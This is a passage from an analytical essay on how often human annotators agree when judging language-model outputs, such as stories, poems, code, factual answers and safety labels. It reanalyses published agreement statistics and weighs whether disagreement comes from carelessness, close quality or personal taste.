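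The published figure is how often one annotator matched the majority of the other three. Suppose a share $p$ of the public prefers one answer, and let $s = p(1-p)$. Ignoring ties, one annotator matches the majority of three others with probability $1 - s - 4s^2$, while two annotators match each other with probability $1 - 2s$. If $L$ is the published rate, averaged over many pairs, agreement between two people must lie within these limits:

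$$\frac{5 - \sqrt{17 - 16L}}{4} \;\leq\; P \;\leq\; L$$

Agreement is at the lower limit if the public splits in the same proportion on every pair, and at the upper limit if, on each pair, the public is either unanimous or evenly split.

| Kind of task | Example | Matched the other three's majority | Two annotators agree (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | Work out the rise in monthly sales | 74.3% | 68% to 74% |
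| Extraction | List the sizes of ticks given in a text | 73.8% | 68% to 74% |
| Questions with a source text | Name the first surgical anaesthetic | 71.9% | 66% to 72% |
| Fact checking | Find the most cited AI papers of 2022 | 71.0% | 66% to 71% |
| Rewriting | Put a sentence into the active voice | 69.9% | 65% to 70% |
| Classification | Decide whether a title sounds childish | 69.8% | 65% to 70% |
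| Generation | Write a poem about tacos | 66.3% | 62% to 66% |
| Summarisation | Summarise a passage in one sentence | 63.4% | 60% to 63% |
| Combining documents | Judge a restaurant from its reviews | 62.8% | 59% to 63% |
| Brainstorming | Suggest what to look for in a car | 62.6% | 59% to 63% |
| Open questions | Say whether tomatoes contain MSG | 59.5% | 57% to 60% |

Generation, the category that contains the poems, ranks seventh out of eleven for agreement. It isn't purely creative, but it is the closest category in the set to creative writing.

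Lyu and colleagues attribute the differences to how easily an answer can be verified. The four categories they list as verifiable (numerical reasoning, extraction, classification and questions with a source text) average 72% agreement. The four they describe as varying in content, detail and tone average 62%, and generation falls between the two groups.

The result for open questions is surprising because many of them have a factual answer, but both chatbots may have got the fact right, leaving annotators to choose by length or detail. Always picking the shorter answer matched the annotators' majorities 61.6% of the time on these questions, slightly more often than a fellow annotator did. On generation tasks, it did no better than chance.

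The exact order of the categories is unreliable. With about 160 pairs in each, the margin of error is roughly six points, and probably more because each instruction appears in four pairs. A program that chose at random should have scored about 48% in every category, but it scored 41% on questions with a source text and 55% on generation. The ten-point gap between the verifiable and open-ended groups is much more reliable than the seven-point gap between poems and tomatoes. The ten-point gap also fits the small German sample in the previous section, where people agreed far more about mathematics than about writing.

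### Two questions about the same texts

A stricter comparison keeps the texts fixed and changes only the question. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*. They had six language models write short stories to detailed instructions, such as including an exact phrase or ending with a particular event. Each model wrote one version after receiving all the instructions at once and another after receiving them over several turns.

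One person and a language model each judged which version in 30 such pairs followed the instructions better and which was better written, with ties allowed.

| Question | Same verdict | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which follows the instructions better? | 63.3% | 0.544 |
| Which is better written? | 40.0% | 0.078 |

With three possible verdicts, chance agreement would be about a third, so agreement on writing quality was barely above chance. Inconsistency in the model's verdicts doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers swapped the order of the stories, the model gave the same verdict on 77% of pairs for instructions and 83% for quality. Its verdicts on quality were fairly consistent, but the human judges often disagreed with them.

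These figures measure agreement between a person and a machine, and 30 pairs is a very small sample. Treating the two sets of verdicts as independent gives the 23-point difference a margin of error of about 25 points. No second person judged the same pairs, so people may disagree about instructions more than this comparison suggests.

Singh and colleagues measured agreement between people on writing quality. Three unpaid volunteers scored 100 stories from 1 to 5, with alphas of 0.232 for craft, 0.213 for effectiveness in the genre, 0.201 for structure, 0.077 for characterisation and 0.036 for originality. By the arcsine formula used for scored stories, these values correspond to agreement on 51% to 57% of pairs. The true percentages may be somewhat higher, because alpha also counts differences in leniency as disagreement.

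A much larger comparison of this kind comes from J. A. Meaney and colleagues (2021), who had 20 people rate each of 10,000 short texts. Spangher and colleagues cite the study's alpha as 0.12 for funniness and 0.52 for offensiveness. At those levels, two people would agree on which of two random texts is funnier about 54% of the time, and on which is more offensive about 67% of the time.

People evidently agreed more about what was offensive than about what was funny, at least on these texts. Part of the difference may come from the material. If most of the texts were harmless and a few were plainly offensive, raters could easily tell them apart, while the texts may have varied less in how funny they were.

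### Safety labels and safety preferences

Offensiveness is close to what developers mean by safety. They collect two kinds of safety judgment: safety labels, which record whether a text is harmful, and safety preferences, which record which of two texts is less harmful. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected both from one group of more than 70 workers, who judged answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to questions people designed to provoke harmful replies.

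| Judgment | Agreement between workers |
|---|---|
| Is this answer safe or unsafe? | 81.68% |
| Which answer is more helpful? | 62.39% |
| Which answer is less harmful? | 60.91% |

The workers called 44.64% of answers safe, so chance agreement on the labels was about 51% and kappa was 0.63. For the two preferences, the $2P - 1$ rule gives 0.25 and 0.22. The same people thus agreed well about harm when they labeled answers but poorly when they compared them.

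The whole drop could be due to how similar the paired answers are. A safety label can be thought of as comparing an answer with an imaginary borderline case. Under the assumptions behind the arcsine formula, and with labels split nearly evenly, people who agree on 82% of labels would also agree on 82% of comparisons between answers drawn at random from the whole collection. But Ji and colleagues had workers rank answers that the same model gave to the same question. If someone asks how to make a dangerous drug and both answers explain it, they may be about equally unsafe.

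The ranking procedure makes the low agreement figure more striking. Workers saw a safety label on each answer and had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, so two workers who saw the same labels would automatically agree on any pair with one safe and one unsafe answer. If one pair in ten were like that, agreement on the other pairs would be only about 57%.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also found that people disagree about safety when they compare answers. The study sampled disagreements from MultiPref, a collection of 10,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, with each comparison judged by four annotators. In a fifth of the sample, both answers were refusals, and the annotators differed over which way of refusing was better.

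Recent figures for safety labels are at least as high as those from 2023. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators decided whether a system should allow, warn about, review or refuse requests that combined images and text. They agreed on 23,787 of 27,819 cases, or 85.5%. Both chose "allow" in 55% of cases, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. The published counts imply a kappa between about 0.74 and 0.77, whichever labels the disagreements involved.

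Agreement can stay high even on borderline cases. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals labelled actions by programs that operate a phone for a user as safe, unsafe or botched. On 40 cases that the researchers had chosen as borderline, they agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.748. With so few cases, the interval for kappa is wide (0.57 to 0.91), but even its lower end is well above the value for harmlessness preferences.

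Safety labels are harder to agree on for a chatbot's answers than for users' questions. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people per text judged whether it broke a stated safety rule, in 13 language settings. Individuals matched the dataset's label, which a language model had produced, 88.1% of the time on simple questions and 72.6% on answers. The formula for predictable votes in the previous section implies that two people agreed on at least 79% of the questions and 60% of the answers.

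The 61% agreement on harmlessness preferences is the relevant safety figure to compare with stories and jokes, because those judgments also involve choosing between two texts. General readers of random literary extracts agreed at most 57% of the time, so the gap is only a few points. It would be 25 points using the safety labels.

### Coding comparisons and filtered votes

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, seem to provide exactly the breakdown needed for coding. Their dataset has more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with agreement by domain:

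| Domain | Pairs | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 |
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.894 |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | 0.857 |

The researchers calculated these values after removing disagreement, so the almost perfect agreement they show on everything can't be taken at face value. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three votes that were closest together and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points.

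With five annotators, this filter discards the minority's votes but can't remove any pair for disagreement. At least three of the five always favour the same answer, and votes on the same side are never more than two points apart.

The filter would produce a high kappa even from random votes. If five people each picked one of the six grades at random, the weighted kappa of the three closest votes would be about 0.89. With three people voting at random, the filter would drop 72% of pairs, and kappa on the rest would be about 0.83. The actual annotators were not voting at random, since they had relevant qualifications and had to justify each choice. But the published values can't show how often they agreed, or whether they agreed more about code than about general requests.

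The lower value for other languages is also hard to interpret. Those annotators came from a different company and gave fewer extreme verdicts. Weighted kappa divides disagreement by the overall spread of votes, so it falls when people avoid the ends of the scale. Judging by the spread of the final scores, they disagreed about as much as annotators in the general category.

Agreement on HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, was much higher with filtering than without it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.878 for the filtered preferences, while Zhang and colleagues obtained 0.389 after restoring all the annotations. The gap may not be due to filtering alone, because Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from separate helpfulness scores, while the filtered figure came from direct comparisons.

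The reported value for MultiPref, also unfiltered, is 0.268. Treating these values as correlations gives agreement of about 63% for HelpSteer2 and 59% for MultiPref. Both datasets consist mostly of everyday requests to chatbots, including some for creative writing. Neither value is broken down by subject.

There is very little evidence on coding beyond the handful of questions in the German sample. Coding comparisons involve more than whether the program runs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues told annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed accepted style, and programmers can reasonably disagree about both.

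### Facts, manuscripts and story craft

Factual judgments vary just as much with the question. Spangher and colleagues got most of their figures from a language-model agent that searched the web for studies and then checked each statistic against the paper. Many of the figures match their criterion only loosely, since a study may have measured a whole story or manuscript when the criterion concerned one aspect of it. The figures also come from different people judging different texts, so they are weaker evidence than the studies with a single pool.

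| What people judged | Annotators and material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether evidence supports a claim | 5 annotators, 7,506 claims | Kappa 0.68 |
| Readability of a passage | 7 raters, 30 passages | Median kappa 0.50 |
| Accuracy of news articles | 3 professional fact-checkers, 207 articles | Kappa 0.38 |
| Structure, pacing and similar story-craft tests | 3 experts per story, 48 stories | Kappa 0.27 to 0.39 |
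| Style of humour in a text | 3 annotators, 200 texts | Kappa 0.27 and 0.28 |
| Merit of a scientific manuscript | Journal reviewers, 48 studies | Mean kappa 0.17 |

Professional fact-checkers agreed about whole articles no more closely than experts did about some aspects of a story. A claim is usually one sentence that annotators can compare with a piece of evidence. An article may contain dozens of claims, some accurate and others misleading, so fact-checkers must also decide how much each one matters.

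Agreement is lower still in peer review, even though reviewers are specialists and much of what they assess is factual. Mathematicians can also disagree about proofs. When Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 of them whether a particular proof was valid, their answers were split.

These values do not show that people agree more about stories than about science. The story-craft values come from *Art or Artifice?*, where the gap in quality between magazine fiction and early chatbots' stories could account for most of the agreement. Journal reviewers rarely face such a wide gap. The range of 0.27 to 0.39 covers only the tests on which experts agreed least, and other tests in the same study, including those for endings and theme, reached 0.40 to 0.66.

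That one study strongly affects the compilation's totals. Spangher and colleagues found agreement figures for 679 of the criteria that language models can already convey to one another or may learn to, and classed agreement as low for 357 of them (53%). The story-craft tests supplied 131 of those 357.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also provides some evidence from direct comparisons of factual answers. On its site, researchers ask scientific questions and choose between two machine-written answers that cite papers. They picked a winner 89% of the time, much more often than visitors to Chatbot Arena. Yet the best automatic judge predicted their choices only 65.1% of the time, compared with 73% for the best off-the-shelf judge on the filtered Reddit stories of *LitBench*.

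By the formula for predictable votes, a rate of 65.1% means that two such researchers would agree at least 55% of the time. They might agree far more often, since the judge may have missed errors that any specialist would notice. Agreement can be high on narrower scientific tasks. Three evaluators for *PaperArena* (2025), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, reached an alpha of 0.83.

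### The figures on one scale

The table below gives the main results as agreement in a balanced two-way choice, where chance is 50%. For category labels, a kappa of $\kappa$ becomes $(1 + \kappa)/2$, the reverse of the $2P - 1$ rule. For graded scales, the arcsine formula gives the estimate. These conversions put the results in the same units but can't correct for differences in annotators or in the quality gap.

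| Judgment | Source | Two-way agreement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing between two texts** | | | |
| Literary excerpts, trained readers | Chakrabarty and colleagues | 76% to 84% | From kappa |
| Numerical reasoning | Lyu and colleagues | 68% to 74% | Calculated limits |
| Cartoon captions, experts | Zhou and colleagues | 60% to 72% | Corrected percentages |
| Generation, including poems | Lyu and colleagues | 62% to 66% | Calculated limits |
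| Chatbot answers, HelpSteer2 | Zhang and colleagues | 63% | From weighted kappa |
| More helpful answer | Ji and colleagues | 62% | Published |
| Less harmful answer | Ji and colleagues | 61% | Published |
| Chatbot answers, MultiPref | Zhang and colleagues | 59% | From weighted kappa |
| Open questions | Lyu and colleagues | 57% to 60% | Calculated limits |
| Random literary extracts, general readers | Chung and colleagues | 57% or less | From kappa |
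| **Judging one text at a time** | | | |
| Allow, warn, review or refuse | *Guarding with Judgment* | 87% to 88% | From calculated kappa |
| Borderline phone actions | *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* | 87% | From kappa |
| Whether evidence supports a claim | Spangher and colleagues | 84% | From kappa |
| Safe or unsafe | Ji and colleagues | 82% | Published |
| Accuracy of news articles | Spangher and colleagues | 69% | From kappa |
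| Offensiveness of short texts | Spangher and colleagues | 67% | From alpha |
| Merit of a manuscript | Spangher and colleagues | 59% | From kappa |
| Writing quality of stories | Singh and colleagues | 51% to 57% | From alpha |
| Funniness of short texts | Spangher and colleagues | 54% | From alpha |

The claim that creative work produces the least agreement is only partly true. When people chose between two texts, general readers of literary extracts agreed least often, but agreement on several kinds of non-creative comparison was only a few points higher. Differences that small could easily come from the conversions or the choice of pairs. Trained readers of literary excerpts agreed more often than any group in the table that compared factual or safety answers, although many of their pairs compared a trained writer's work with that of a 2024 chatbot with obvious writing habits.

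People can also agree closely about creative texts when they judge what a text does rather than how good it is. Spangher and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.82 for whether a television scene contains parody, and 0.78 for which meanings a pun plays on. Both are higher than the figures for many judgments unrelated to art. For hate speech, they cite alphas of only 0.18 to 0.29, from 56 people who rated 20 tweets. That is far below the usual agreement on safety labels, perhaps because safety annotators generally work from a detailed policy.

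Agreement is lowest when people judge how funny or original something is. It was 0.12 for funniness and 0.036 for the originality of stories, and Spangher and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.19 among three comedians who rated the originality of 240 jokes. This narrower claim has good support, because Meaney and colleagues found much more agreement about how offensive texts were than about how funny the same texts were.

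In a direct test, one group of people would compare poems, programs, factual answers and replies to dangerous requests, and researchers would publish every vote. The test could include several pairs of models in each domain, some close in ability and others far apart, because the quality gap between the same two models can vary by domain. A stronger model may solve a problem that a weaker one gets wrong, yet write a poem that is hardly better. Researchers could then see whether people still agree less about the poems when the better model wins equally often in each domain.

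## Whether disagreement is error, closeness or taste

Low agreement on stories, poems and jokes can have three sources. Some judgments are careless or unstable, because the reader clicks without reading or would choose differently tomorrow. Some pairs are so close in quality that readers have little basis for choosing between them. And readers can have lasting differences in taste. Better pay and attention checks would reduce carelessness, but they would not remove disagreement that comes from taste.

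These sources of disagreement can produce the same raw agreement. Suppose two crowds compare pairs of poems, and each pair has one rhymed poem and one unrhymed. Everyone in the first crowd chooses by tossing a coin, while in the second, half the members always choose the rhymed poem and half always choose the unrhymed one. Two people drawn from either crowd will agree half the time, so kappa is 0 in both. But if they judge the same pairs again a week later, the coin-tossers will repeat half of their choices, while the divided crowd will repeat all of theirs.

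### What each explanation predicts

Let $q_{ri}$ be the probability that reader $r$ picks the left-hand text in pair $i$ on any one occasion. If $S$ is self-consistency and $P$ is raw agreement, then

$$1 - P = (1 - S) + 2V$$

where $V$ is how much $q_{ri}$ varies between readers of the same pair (its variance), averaged over pairs. The left side is the disagreement between people. Readers' own instability contributes $1 - S$, and lasting differences between them contribute the rest. The amount of disagreement due to taste is therefore $S - P$, which is zero for the coin-tossers and 50 percentage points for the divided crowd.

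The quality gap has no separate term because it affects disagreement through the other two. When neither text is generally better, the choice depends on hesitation or taste. In the earlier example, poem ratings were 20% shared taste, 50% private taste, and 30% moods and slips. By the arcsine formula, two readers would agree on 56% of pairs, and each would repeat 75% of their own choices. If the poems differed twice as much in general appeal, agreement would rise to 67% and self-consistency to 80%.

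If private taste didn't exist, and moods and slips accounted for the whole 80%, agreement would still be 56% and would still rise to 67% with the wider gap. But readers judging the same pair again would repeat their own choice no more often than they agreed with each other. So although the caption experts agreed more often on captions further apart in rank, that result can't show whether hesitation or taste decided their choices between closer ones.

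Careless clicking limits how often readers can agree. If a quarter of all answers are random, two readers will agree on at most 78% of pairs, even when one text is much worse than the other.

Without repeated judgments, researchers can use a program to look for taste. A program trained on one reader's past choices can learn only what is stable in them. If it predicts that reader better than any program for the whole crowd could, the reader must have a taste of their own. The formula for predictable votes, turned around, gives the best accuracy $a$ that a program for the whole crowd could reach:

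$$a \leq \tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{P - \tfrac{1}{2}}{2}}$$

When two readers agree 57% of the time, this limit is about 69%.

| Source of disagreement | Judging the same pair again | Texts further apart in quality | Program trained on one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless clicking | Readers repeat half their choices | Careless answers stay random | Has nothing to learn |
| Hesitation over close texts | Readers repeat themselves about as often as they agree with others | Agreement rises | Can't beat the best program for the crowd |
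| Different tastes | Readers repeat themselves more often than they agree with others | Agreement rises where quality outweighs taste | Can beat the best program for the crowd |

### The same annotators a month later

In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues had annotators return to a comparison task after a month. Each item had a sample of an author's writing, a request, and two responses by GPT-4o. The model was given the author's writing for only one of the responses. The requests included product reviews, blog posts, song lyrics, news articles and short stories.

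| Question | First round, 396 items | Second round, 129 items |
|---|---|---|
| Which response better covers the requested content? | 0.779 | 0.736 |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | 0.641 | 0.615 |
| Which would you use to write your own? | 0.400 | 0.385 |

The first-round figures measure agreement between the three annotators. It is unclear what the second-round figures measure, because Jangra and colleagues describe them as both statistics for the three annotators and agreement "across the two annotation studies".

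If the figures measure agreement between annotators, they show only that the group was about as divided as before. People answering at random between two options would also agree half the time in both rounds. If the figures measure how often annotators repeated their own answers, then people agreed with themselves about as often as they agreed with each other. The difference $S - P$ would then be close to zero, which would be evidence against lasting personal tastes.

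Even this second reading would be weak evidence, because annotators seldom picked a winner. They could answer that both responses were similar or that neither was any good, and "both" was the most common answer to all three questions. In the first round, the three annotators chose one response on only 91, 35 and 43 of the 396 items, apparently when judging style. If all their other answers were "both", they could have agreed 74% of the time by chance, which is more than the actual 64%. Jangra and colleagues put chance agreement at 20%, which would be right only if annotators used all five answers equally often.

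The content and style questions also have annotators judge how well a response fits something else, not whether they like it. Only the question about which response to use comes close to measuring preference, and it had the lowest agreement.

A proper retest could be small. If Chung and colleagues had shown each of their 60 readers 20 pairs twice, the 1,200 repeated judgments would have measured self-consistency to within about three percentage points. The gap between showings would have to be long enough for readers to forget their answers, though their tastes could also change in that time.

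### Did seven students weigh the same qualities differently?

The students who judged stories for *psychological depth* never saw the same pair twice either. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* instead compares each student's overall choices with that student's choices on five separate qualities. For six of the seven students, the best-matching quality had a Cohen's kappa between 0.47 and 0.83, which means the two choices coincided on roughly 74% to 92% of pairs. Picking the best of five qualities inflates these values only slightly, since random answers would have given an average best kappa of about 0.15.

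This rules out random clicking on every question, but it doesn't show that the students would have made the same choices a week later. They gave all six answers about a pair in one sitting, so a student who picked a favourite on a whim and favoured it throughout would also have a high kappa. In a survey afterwards, all seven said they were confident in their judgments. Three reported fatigue, of whom one said it would have changed their answers and two said "maybe".

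To see whether the students weighed the qualities differently, the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each student that predicted their overall choices from their choices on the five qualities. Two students relied mainly on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave substantial weight to most of the qualities. Grouping the students by kappa instead of regression weights produced similar clusters.

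With 60 pairs per student, these weights are very imprecise. If a student's overall choice matched their choice on engagement in 44 pairs, split evenly between the two sides of the screen, a regression on engagement alone would give engagement a weight of 2.0 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 3.2. Two such students' weights would have to differ by about 1.6 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Estimating five weights at once makes each even less certain, because students tended to favour the same story on several qualities.

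The evidence for the clusters is no stronger. The clustering method will sort any seven people into groups, even if their weights are random. The two sets of clusters also come from the same votes, so their similarity doesn't independently confirm them. The researchers call the clusters exploratory and don't claim that they describe readers in general.

A more basic problem with the explanation is that the students also disagreed about the separate qualities. If they had differed only in how they valued the qualities, they should have agreed closely on each one. But even on empathy, where they agreed most, agreement was only seven points higher than on overall preference. So most of the disagreement was there before they had to weigh the qualities against each other.

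The students' general leanings are better evidence of taste. The student who chose the reasoning models' stories most often did so 43 percentage points more often than the student who chose them least. If all seven students had favoured those models equally, the gap would typically have been about 17 points by chance. A gap as wide as 43 points requires leanings that persist across dozens of different stories, which is a form of self-consistency even though no pair appeared twice. The same two students chose opposite stories in all four of the narrowly divided pairs for which the researchers print comments. In one, the student who usually avoided the reasoning models called a story "very nonsensical", and the student who usually chose them called it "very cute". The researchers picked these pairs to illustrate disagreement, so they are weak evidence.

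The researchers estimated how much students' leanings towards one kind of model varied in each of the three match-ups. Their estimates imply that these differences account for only about two to five of the 48 percentage points of disagreement on overall preference. Students may also have had lasting tastes in subject, humour or narrative voice, which would not show up as a preference for one model. The study can't separate such tastes from hesitation.

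### Predicting one reader's choices

Chung and colleagues tested whether a language model could learn an individual's taste. For each of their 60 readers, they trained a model on 90 of the reader's 100 choices and tested it on the other ten. They did this ten times, so that every choice was tested once. On average, the models predicted 75.8% of choices correctly. The same kind of model, trained on the majority choices of each trio of readers, predicted 67.7% of majority choices correctly.

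The way Chung and colleagues scored the models could have produced this difference, although it looks like evidence that individuals have consistent tastes that the majority vote hides. They tested each model after each of ten passes through the training data and kept the best test score. With only ten test choices, a model can score very well after one of those passes by luck.

Suppose that a program guesses at random, and that its guesses after each epoch are independent. Let $F(k)$ be the probability that it gets at most $k$ of the ten test choices right. The expected best score over ten epochs is

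$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} \left[1 - F(k)^{10}\right] \approx 7.4$$

or 74%. Each test of the majority model used about 200 pairs, so luck had much less effect.

| Model | Choices per test | Guessing, one epoch | Guessing, best of ten epochs | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual readers | About 10 | 50% | 74% | 75.8% |
| Majority of three | About 200 | 50% | 55% | 67.7% |

Under these assumptions, an individual model with a true accuracy of only 52% would score about 75.7% on average. The real inflation was probably smaller, because a model's predictions change only partly from one epoch to the next. If ten epochs were equivalent to three independent attempts, guessing would score 63%. The individual models scored around 70% after training on just 15 choices. Independent guesses would have scored higher, so the epochs can't have been fully independent. Still, the eight-point advantage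 over the majority model is weak evidence of personal taste.

Results from methods that involved no choice of epoch are more reliable. Logistic regression trained on one reader's choices was right about 62% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 61% of the time when given a profile of the reader that another model had written from 90 choices. The regression result is based on nearly 6,000 test choices, too many for chance to explain it, so the readers can't all have been clicking at random.

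But 62% is below the 69% that a program for the whole crowd might reach, so it doesn't show that readers' tastes differ. A model trained on one person can learn what most people like. Nearly all the readers shared one preference. When a pair had one human-written text and one machine-written text, only six of the 60 readers chose the human-written one more often. And o4-mini predicted majority choices about as well as the trained model did, without seeing any of the readers' choices.

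Another model used one set of weights for everybody, with small adjustments based on each person's answers to a survey about their reading. It predicted 63% of the choices of people who were not in its training data, about the same share as the regressions trained on a person's own choices. The researchers also used this model's test scores to choose when to stop training it, but each test included about 600 choices from new readers, so this probably raised the result by no more than a few percentage points. The result may also be higher because the training data included judgments of the same pairs by other members of the same trios.

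This doesn't rule out personal taste, because the shared model was trained on nearly 4,900 choices and each individual regression on only 90. A fairer test would compare both kinds of model on the same unseen choices by individual readers and use separate pairs to choose the epoch. If the individual models then scored well above 69%, that would be strong evidence that readers have tastes of their own. The dataset is public, so other researchers could run this test without recruiting anyone.

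Chung and colleagues also tried to describe how tastes differed. A language model scored every extract on 13 features, such as suspense, dialogue and sensory imagery, and the researchers estimated how strongly each reader favoured each feature. They then sorted the readers into ten clusters. Most readers had only mild preferences, but one, who was in a cluster alone, had an extreme preference for dialogue. All nine readers in a cluster that tended to choose suspenseful extracts had said in the survey that they enjoyed crime, mystery or thrillers. They answered the survey before reading the extracts, which makes the match suggestive, but with so many features and survey questions, some matches would occur by chance.

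The check on these profiles had a 90% success rate, but it doesn't show that readers have lasting preferences. The researchers gave new annotators a profile and two texts and asked which text fitted the profile better. They had built each profile by subtracting the rejected text's scores from the chosen text's scores, so the new annotators could have identified the chosen text even if the original reader had picked it at random. The result shows only that the 13 features describe differences between texts.

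### The same novel in two translations

A reader may prefer one extract to another because it has dragons in it. Comparing two translations of the same passage rules out that kind of preference, because the plot and characters are the same in both. For *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) hired 15 avid readers to compare human and machine translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. Two people read about 8,000 words of each novel in both versions, without knowing which was the machine translation, and said which version they would rather continue reading. At least a day later, they compared the same text in passages of about 300 words.

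| What the two readers compared | Chose the same version |
|---|---|
| Whole excerpts | 40.0% (6 of 15) |
| Short passages | 63.7% |
| Short passages, without those marked similar in quality | 72.2% |
| Short passages where both found one version much better | 79.5% |

The rise in agreement from 63.7% to 79.5% is good evidence that closeness causes some of the disagreement. When two readers both felt strongly, they usually preferred the same piece. If fixed, opposite tastes were all that divided readers, these pairs would have disagreed as often as any others.

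Even when two readers both saw a large difference between the versions, they chose opposite ones about a fifth of the time. Closeness is unlikely to explain these disagreements. Inattention is also unlikely, because readers had to highlight good and bad phrases and write a reason for every choice. Taste is the most plausible explanation, although the study never repeated a passage to check whether readers would make the same choice again. These disagreements are a small part of the whole, since readers expressed a strong preference in only a third of their judgments.

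A general preference for the human translations explains part of the agreement on short passages. Readers chose them 67.6% of the time, which would by itself produce 56% agreement. The readers also agreed about particular books. The machine version won only 4% of the comparisons for one novel but 88% for another, *Hooked*, where both readers favoured it. (The published chance-corrected figure for short passages, 0.355, uses a coefficient called AC1, which assumes less chance agreement than kappa does when votes lean one way. With left/right coding, kappa would be 0.27.)

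Agreement was lower on whole excerpts than on passages, which is harder to interpret. If readers formed their overall opinion by adding up their reactions to each passage, slips would tend to cancel out and agreement should be higher on excerpts. The difference could be chance, since there were only 15 novels and the 95% interval runs from 16% to 68%. If the true rate were 63.7%, as it was for passages, six or fewer matches would still occur about one time in 20.

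The order of reading could also have lowered agreement on excerpts. For each novel, one reader began with the human version and the other with the machine version, so any tendency to favour the first or second version read would have made the two readers more likely to disagree. Ferstler and colleagues found no significant effect of order, but 30 choices are too few to rule out a moderate one.

Readers' guesses about who had translated each version may have mattered more. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, they believed the version they preferred was the human one, but they identified the machine correctly in only 17. If they had guessed first and then chosen accordingly, two readers of the same novel would have agreed only about 51% of the time. That disagreement would come from mistaken beliefs about authorship, even if readers wanted the same thing from a translation. They could just as well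 have decided which version they liked and then assumed a person had translated it.

The study contains something close to a retest, because each reader chose a version of the whole excerpt and later chose again, passage by passage. Ferstler and colleagues have released the judgments, so anyone could check how often readers' later choices favoured the version they first preferred. If readers usually kept to their first preference but differed from the other person who read the same novel, that would be evidence of taste, though some might keep to it only because they remembered it.
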